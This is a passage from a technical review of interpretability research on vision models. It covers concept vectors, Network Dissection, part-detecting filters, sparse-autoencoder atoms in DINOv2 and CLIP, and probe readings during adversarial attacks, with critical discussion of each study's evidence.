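Stripes are either present or absent, more or less, but the size of a cell nucleus is a matter of degree. Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller (2018), in *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology*, therefore fitted v by least squares to measured values. The derivative has the same form, and only v differs: it comes from a probe for a continuous quantity instead of a classifier. They also replaced the share of positive values with

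Br = R² × (mean of S / standard deviation of S)

so that a badly fitted vector counts for less, and divided all the scores by the largest absolute value.

Their network classified patches of breast lymph node tissue as tumour or not, with 92 per cent accuracy. The contrast of the nuclei's texture had a TCAV score of 0.75 and a Br of 0.25, so more contrast tended to push the network towards "tumour". A measure of how strongly neighbouring grey levels are related had a TCAV score of 0.1 and a Br of −1, so higher values pushed the network away from "tumour". For the Euler coefficient, a measure of the nuclei's shape, the fit was unstable and Br was close to zero, but the measure still counted as relevant under a significance test on the TCAV score.

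Graziani and colleagues criticise TCAV for not accounting for the size of the sensitivities, but Br is also largely independent of it. Doubling every S leaves the ratio unchanged, so Br mostly measures how consistent an effect is. Sensitivities of about 0.01 that vary by 0.001 give a ratio of 10, while sensitivities of about 1 that vary by 0.5 give a ratio of 2. The R² factor in Br also needs to be computed on held-out data, because the vectors came from 300 patches and a flattened layer has far more activations than that.

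A more serious problem is that v consists of probe weights rather than the activation pattern. Suppose that, in the vase example, a later output depends only on the lamp, F = a₂, so its gradient is (0, 1). The derivative along the gloss probe's weights, (1, −1), is −1, and the researcher would conclude that gloss lowers the output. The derivative along the activation pattern, (1, 0), is 0, which is correct. If the pattern is scaled as for steering, the derivative also gives the change in the output per unit of gloss. It still describes only a very small step, so like any gradient it can be zero where the output has levelled off.

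### Describing a unit over its whole range

Researchers often look at the pictures that activate a unit most to find out what it responds to. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) tested how much of a unit's effect those pictures account for. They set each unit of ResNet-50 to zero in turn and measured the change in accuracy and loss on every ImageNet validation picture. The table gives the share of a unit's total effect that comes from the pictures that activate it most, averaged over all units.

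| Most strongly activating pictures included (%) | Share of total effect (%) |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 10.2 |
| 10 | 31.4 |
| 50 | 77.5 |

The top pictures matter more than average ones, but more than two thirds of the effect lies outside the top tenth. One unit in the last group of layers responded most strongly to snow and skiing and more weakly to dogs, so its top pictures alone would not have shown the response to dogs.

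Oikarinen and Weng's alternative is to predict the unit's value on all pictures from a weighted sum of up to ten concepts:

activation ≈ w₁ P(snow | x) + w₂ P(dog | x) + …

The probabilities come from human labels or from the image and text model SigLIP. The paper describes this method as the inverse of a linear probe because it predicts one unit from many concepts.

On new pictures, the predictions for units in ResNet-50's last group of layers had an average correlation of 0.38 with the true activations, compared with 0.19 for the best earlier method. A correlation of 0.38 accounts for only about 14 per cent of the variance. When Oikarinen and Weng replaced the real activations in the network with the predicted ones, the score was 0.07, where 1 is a perfect substitute and 0 is no better than using the unit's mean. Most of what these units do therefore remains unexplained, perhaps because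 many of them have no short description.

The full range matters especially for scalar features, because they encode a quantity at every value, not only at the top. If a unit's value rises with distance, the pictures with the highest values might all show mountains, and the unit would look like a mountain detector. Only pictures in the middle of the range would show that its value also differs between a car at 10 metres and one at 20. The top examples also can't separate the effects of quantities that a unit combines. If a unit computes 0.1 × speed + 0.5 × contrast, the clips with the highest values are both fast and high in contrast, so either label seems to fit.

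Lists of concepts describe such units poorly, because each entry is the probability that something is present. A unit for gloss might be described by a small weight on "satin" and a large one on "mirror". If measurements of speed, contrast and size are available, one can use them in the weighted sum instead of the words. Joseph and colleagues did much the same when they fitted each unit's value to the sine and cosine of the direction of motion.

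## Whether features correspond to parts of objects

Features for parts such as wheels, ears or handles need different tests from features for properties such as gloss or speed, because a part is either present or absent at a given place in an image, while a property varies by degree. If a unit's value is 0.4 for one wheel and 0.8 for another, the second may be larger, sharper or less hidden, but it isn't more of a wheel. Researchers therefore usually set a threshold and compare the places where the unit exceeds it with the places where people have marked the part. Applying a threshold to a gloss feature would discard most of the information about how glossy a surface is.

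A unit that corresponds to wheels should respond to them wherever they occur, on buses and prams as well as cars. It shouldn't respond to their usual surroundings, such as the dark strip of road under a car, when no wheel is present. It should also respond to a wheel shown alone on a plain background. Ordinary street photographs are a poor test of the last two conditions because wheels and road nearly always appear together.

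### Comparing units with labelled regions

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, scored the units of convolutional networks against photographs in which people had labelled individual regions. The labels covered 234 kinds of part, as well as objects, materials, textures and colours. For each unit, the researchers found the value that it exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of places across all the pictures, and counted it as active above that value. The score for a unit and a concept is the intersection over union:

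IoU = (area where the unit is active and the label applies) / (area where at least one of the two holds)

A unit counted as a detector if its best score exceeded 0.04. This threshold is lenient, because an active area and a labelled area of equal size need to overlap by only about 8 per cent. Other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. The score can also miss detectors of small parts. If a part covers 0.01 per cent of the total picture area and a unit is active on 0.5 per cent, the unit scores at most 0.02, even if it covers every instance of the part.

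People judged whether the labels described the regions that most strongly activated units in AlexNet, an early image classifier trained here to recognise scenes. In the last convolutional layer, they accepted 71 per cent of the automatic labels for units whose meaning was clear to people, compared with 91 per cent of labels written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37 and 82 per cent.

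Bau and colleagues then rotated the activation space of the last convolutional layer at random. A rotation preserves all the information in a layer, including everything a linear probe can read, but the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80 per cent. The match between units and concepts therefore depends on these particular axes. AlexNet applies a nonlinear function to each of these units separately, so the result may not hold for the residual stream of a transformer.

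In *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016) used a stricter test. They took a version of AlexNet trained to detect objects and measured how well the 256 filters in its last convolutional layer detect 105 parts of 16 kinds of object. Their measure, average precision, is high only if a filter finds most instances of a part and seldom responds to anything else. They also made high scores much easier to reach by showing the network cropped objects from its own training pictures, moving and resizing each detection to fit the part better, and searching for the best combination of filters for each part.

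Only 34 of the 105 parts reached an average precision above 30 per cent. The score was 72.3 per cent for a horse's torso but only 6.6 per cent for its ear. For 71 parts, a combination of filters found more than half of the instances, which means many parts scored low because the filters also responded to other things.

For each filter and each kind of object, two annotators then looked at the ten pictures that activated the filter most. They judged that, for a given kind of object, 7 per cent of the filters responded to a part, while most responded to nothing they could name. One filter responded to wheels in pictures of cars, legs in pictures of cows and paws in pictures of cats. It may respond to something that all three share, such as contact with the ground, though someone who had seen only the cars would have called it a wheel detector.

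The filters that matter most for recognition correspond to parts more often. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues set filters to zero one at a time. For each kind of object, an average of nine filters clearly lowered the score for the correct object when set to zero, and 40 per cent of these filters responded to parts.

The researchers also blacked out parts of the pictures. The filters tended to be better at detecting parts whose removal lowered the score more (correlation 0.65), and the researchers conclude that networks mainly learn the parts that help to recognise an object. But larger parts tend both to lower the score more when removed (correlation 0.87) and to be detected better (0.7). Among parts of equal size, the correlation between the drop in score and detection would be only about 0.1, judging by these three figures. A few small parts, such as bicycle wheels and people's heads, are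 exceptions that support the researchers' conclusion.

### A car made of windows, wheels and a body

A match between a unit and a labelled region doesn't show how the network computes the unit's activation or uses it. The best-known attempt to find out is the essay *Zoom In*, which describes how InceptionV1, the classifier with the curve detectors, builds a car detector from units that detect parts of cars. The three units in the preceding layer with the largest weights into the car unit respond to windows, wheels and car bodies, and the weights also specify where each should appear relative to the others.

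The weights show directly that the car unit receives input from the part units, which is evidence of use that no probe can give. *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (2022) objects that looking at three inputs ignores every other connection into the car unit. It also points out that the explanation relies on the wheel unit in the previous layer, which itself needs explaining. One could address the first objection by recomputing the car unit from its three main inputs alone and checking, over many pictures, how closely the result matches the original.

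### A dictionary of 32,000 directions in DINOv2

In a transformer's residual stream, researchers usually look for parts among the directions found by a sparse autoencoder. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, trained one on the base-sized DINOv2, which represents each token with 768 numbers. The autoencoder has a dictionary of 32,000 directions, called atoms, and reconstructs each token from about eight of them. The researchers required each atom to be a weighted average of real activations, to make the dictionary more stable across training runs. The reconstructions account for more than 88 per cent of the variance.

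They then fitted linear probes for three tasks: classifying pictures, segmentation (labelling each patch with a category) and estimating depth. Apart from what the autoencoder misses, a probe's output is a sum of contributions from the atoms, so an atom's importance is

importance = (average coefficient of the atom) × (d · w)

where d is the atom's direction and w the probe's weights. An atom that adds 50 to the output on one token in a thousand is therefore as important as one that adds 0.05 on every token. The measure shows which atoms an attached probe draws on, and not which ones DINOv2 itself uses.

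The three tasks drew on largely different atoms. Classification used a wide range, including atoms for objects and their parts. For segmentation, the 50 most important atoms were all active along the outlines of objects. An outline atom responds to the edge of an animal's limb and to a roofline alike, so it doesn't correspond to any one part.

Fel and colleagues sort atoms used for depth estimation into three families of cues: perspective lines, shadows, and changes in fine texture. They based the families on how the atoms responded to five manipulations of the picture, such as blurring and warping. The evidence for the shadow family is the least specific, because those atoms responded mainly to a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. This filter removes fine texture as well as shadows, and the texture atoms also responded to it. Many other atoms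 responded to a mixture of the manipulations.

### Atoms that are neither parts nor objects

In a blog post about the work, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) report that each category in the classification task tends to have two dominant atoms. For rabbits, one is active on the rabbit and the other on the patches around it. They call the second kind, which is active everywhere except on the object, "Elsewhere" atoms.

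An atom that is active on grass around a rabbit might just detect grass. To check this, the researchers covered random portions of each picture 8,000 times and, for every pixel, averaged the atom's activation over the versions in which that pixel stayed visible. The activation depended most on the animal's pixels, and it disappeared when they removed the animal. They interpret the atom as meaning that the object exists but is not at this patch. They also mention a simpler reading, that DINOv2 spreads evidence about the object over the whole picture. Attention makes this possible, and a classifier that averages all the patches can use the evidence from any of them.

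Comparing active regions with labels, as in Network Dissection, would not identify what activates an Elsewhere atom. The atom's active region might overlap best with "grass" or "carpet" and hardly at all with "rabbit", although the rabbit causes the activation. The masking test is better evidence because it changes the picture. But Fel and colleagues illustrate it with a few animals and don't report how many of the 32,000 atoms behave this way.

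Hundreds of atoms are active only on register tokens, four extra tokens that, like the class token, don't belong to any patch. The researchers describe these atoms as responding to lighting, motion blur, lens effects and artistic style. Lighting and blur vary by degree and affect a whole picture, so the atoms that respond to them are better candidates for scalar features than for parts. Other atoms are active only at certain positions, such as the left edge. Some pairs of atoms also point in nearly opposite directions, such as one for white shirts and one for black shirts. Because the autoencoder's coefficients can't be negative, such a pair may represent the two ends of a single continuous scale.

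Fel and colleagues doubt that directions are the right way to describe concepts. They propose that each token is a sum of several mixtures, for example one of animals, one of colours and one of textures, and that a concept is a landmark or region that the token can be near. Their mathematical argument is that an attention head outputs a weighted average of value vectors, which can't lie outside the shape those vectors span. If the proposal is right, pushing an activation further towards "rabbit" should stop having the intended effect once it reaches the landmark. Their evidence is preliminary. About ten landmarks can reconstruct a picture's tokens as well as the autoencoder does, but the landmarks are chosen separately for each picture, while the autoencoder uses one dictionary for all pictures.

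### Suppressing "blue feathers"

People named nearly all of these atoms by looking at the pictures that activate them most, but a few striking pictures can mislead. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues found that filters responded to 59 of the 105 labelled parts when judged by the top ten pictures, compared with 34 when every instance and every false alarm counted. They suggest that earlier claims about part detectors relied on such strong but unrepresentative responses.

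One way to answer this objection is to edit the feature and check whether the output changes as we would expect from the feature's name. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, did this with a dictionary of 24,576 atoms for layer 11 of a 12-layer CLIP encoder. A linear classifier on the encoder's output identified 200 species of bird with 79.9 per cent accuracy. The researchers selected the wing in a picture of a blue jay and found an atom whose other most strongly activating pictures also showed blue feathers. They then lowered the atom's coefficient. They also added back the autoencoder's reconstruction error, so the edit moved each token along the atom's direction by the change in the coefficient.

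The prediction changed from blue jay to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue plumage. Three other edits had equally sensible results.

| Suppressed feature | Prediction before | Prediction after |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow feathers | Tropical kingbird | Gray kingbird |
| Black necklace | Canada warbler | Wilson's warbler |
| Red feathers | Purple finch | Field sparrow |

The researchers also edited DINOv2 while a linear probe labelled the patches of a picture. Suppressing a "sand" atom everywhere changed the labels of the sandy patches to "earth" and "water" and left the other labels almost unchanged. Suppressing a "car" atom removed both the cars and a van from the labelling, so the name "car" was too narrow for that atom.

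These edits are good evidence that later computation depends on the chosen directions, but weaker evidence that the features are named correctly. Clark's nutcracker may already have been the classifier's second-ranked class for that picture. If so, suppressing an atom that meant "blue jay" would have given the same result, and so might any damage that lowered the blue jay's score. Stevens and colleagues don't report the second-ranked classes or edits of equal size in random directions. They also selected the features by hand and show individual examples, so the success rate is unknown. A more demanding test would suppress the same atom in pictures of other blue birds, where it should also matter, and add it to a picture of a nutcracker, where it should raise the blue jay's score.

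"Blue feathers" also combines a part with a property. Recolouring the wing grey, or showing blue paint with no bird, and measuring the atom's response could separate the two. Editing the picture, as in the masking test on Elsewhere atoms, tests what activates a feature, while editing the activation, as in the blue jay test, tests what the feature does. Naming a feature convincingly requires both kinds of test on the same feature, which neither study reports.

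### Do named properties explain a classifier's errors?

If a feature's name is right, it should also help explain the classifier's mistakes. Adversarial attacks can be used to test this because they produce mistakes on demand. An attack repeatedly changes every pixel very slightly, in the direction that raises the score of a chosen wrong category, until the classifier gives that category. The picture still looks the same to a person.

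In a small preliminary experiment, researchers attacked a CLIP-based classifier of 36 kinds of fruit and vegetable and tracked the readings of linear probes for simple properties. When the attack changed the label from lemon to tomato, the last-layer reading for "ovaloid" fell and the reading for "sphere" rose. When it changed the label from lemon to banana, the reading for "yellow" stayed the same, as expected for two yellow fruits. The change in the shape readings may explain why the classifier labeled the lemon a tomato, but the experiment does not establish this.

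The causal order could also be reversed. In a collection where tomatoes are round and lemons oval, a "sphere" probe can succeed partly by detecting tomatoes. Anything that moves the last layer towards "tomato" would then raise the probe's reading, whether or not shape contributed to the error. The steady reading for "yellow" doesn't help decide between the two explanations, because a probe that detected yellow fruits by category would stay steady too. The researchers weren't confident that their probes measured the named properties.

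They also observed that the "sphere" reading didn't change in layers 0 and 6, and suggested that attacks might be detected by checking whether early and late layers disagree. But the shape probes were less accurate in early layers to begin with, so an unchanged reading there may mean only that the probe wasn't measuring shape.

Fitting the "sphere" probe without any tomatoes or lemons would make it harder for the probe to rely on those categories. A causal test would hold the probe's reading at its original value while the attack runs. If the model still classified the lemon as a tomato, the apparent change in roundness would not be necessary for the error.
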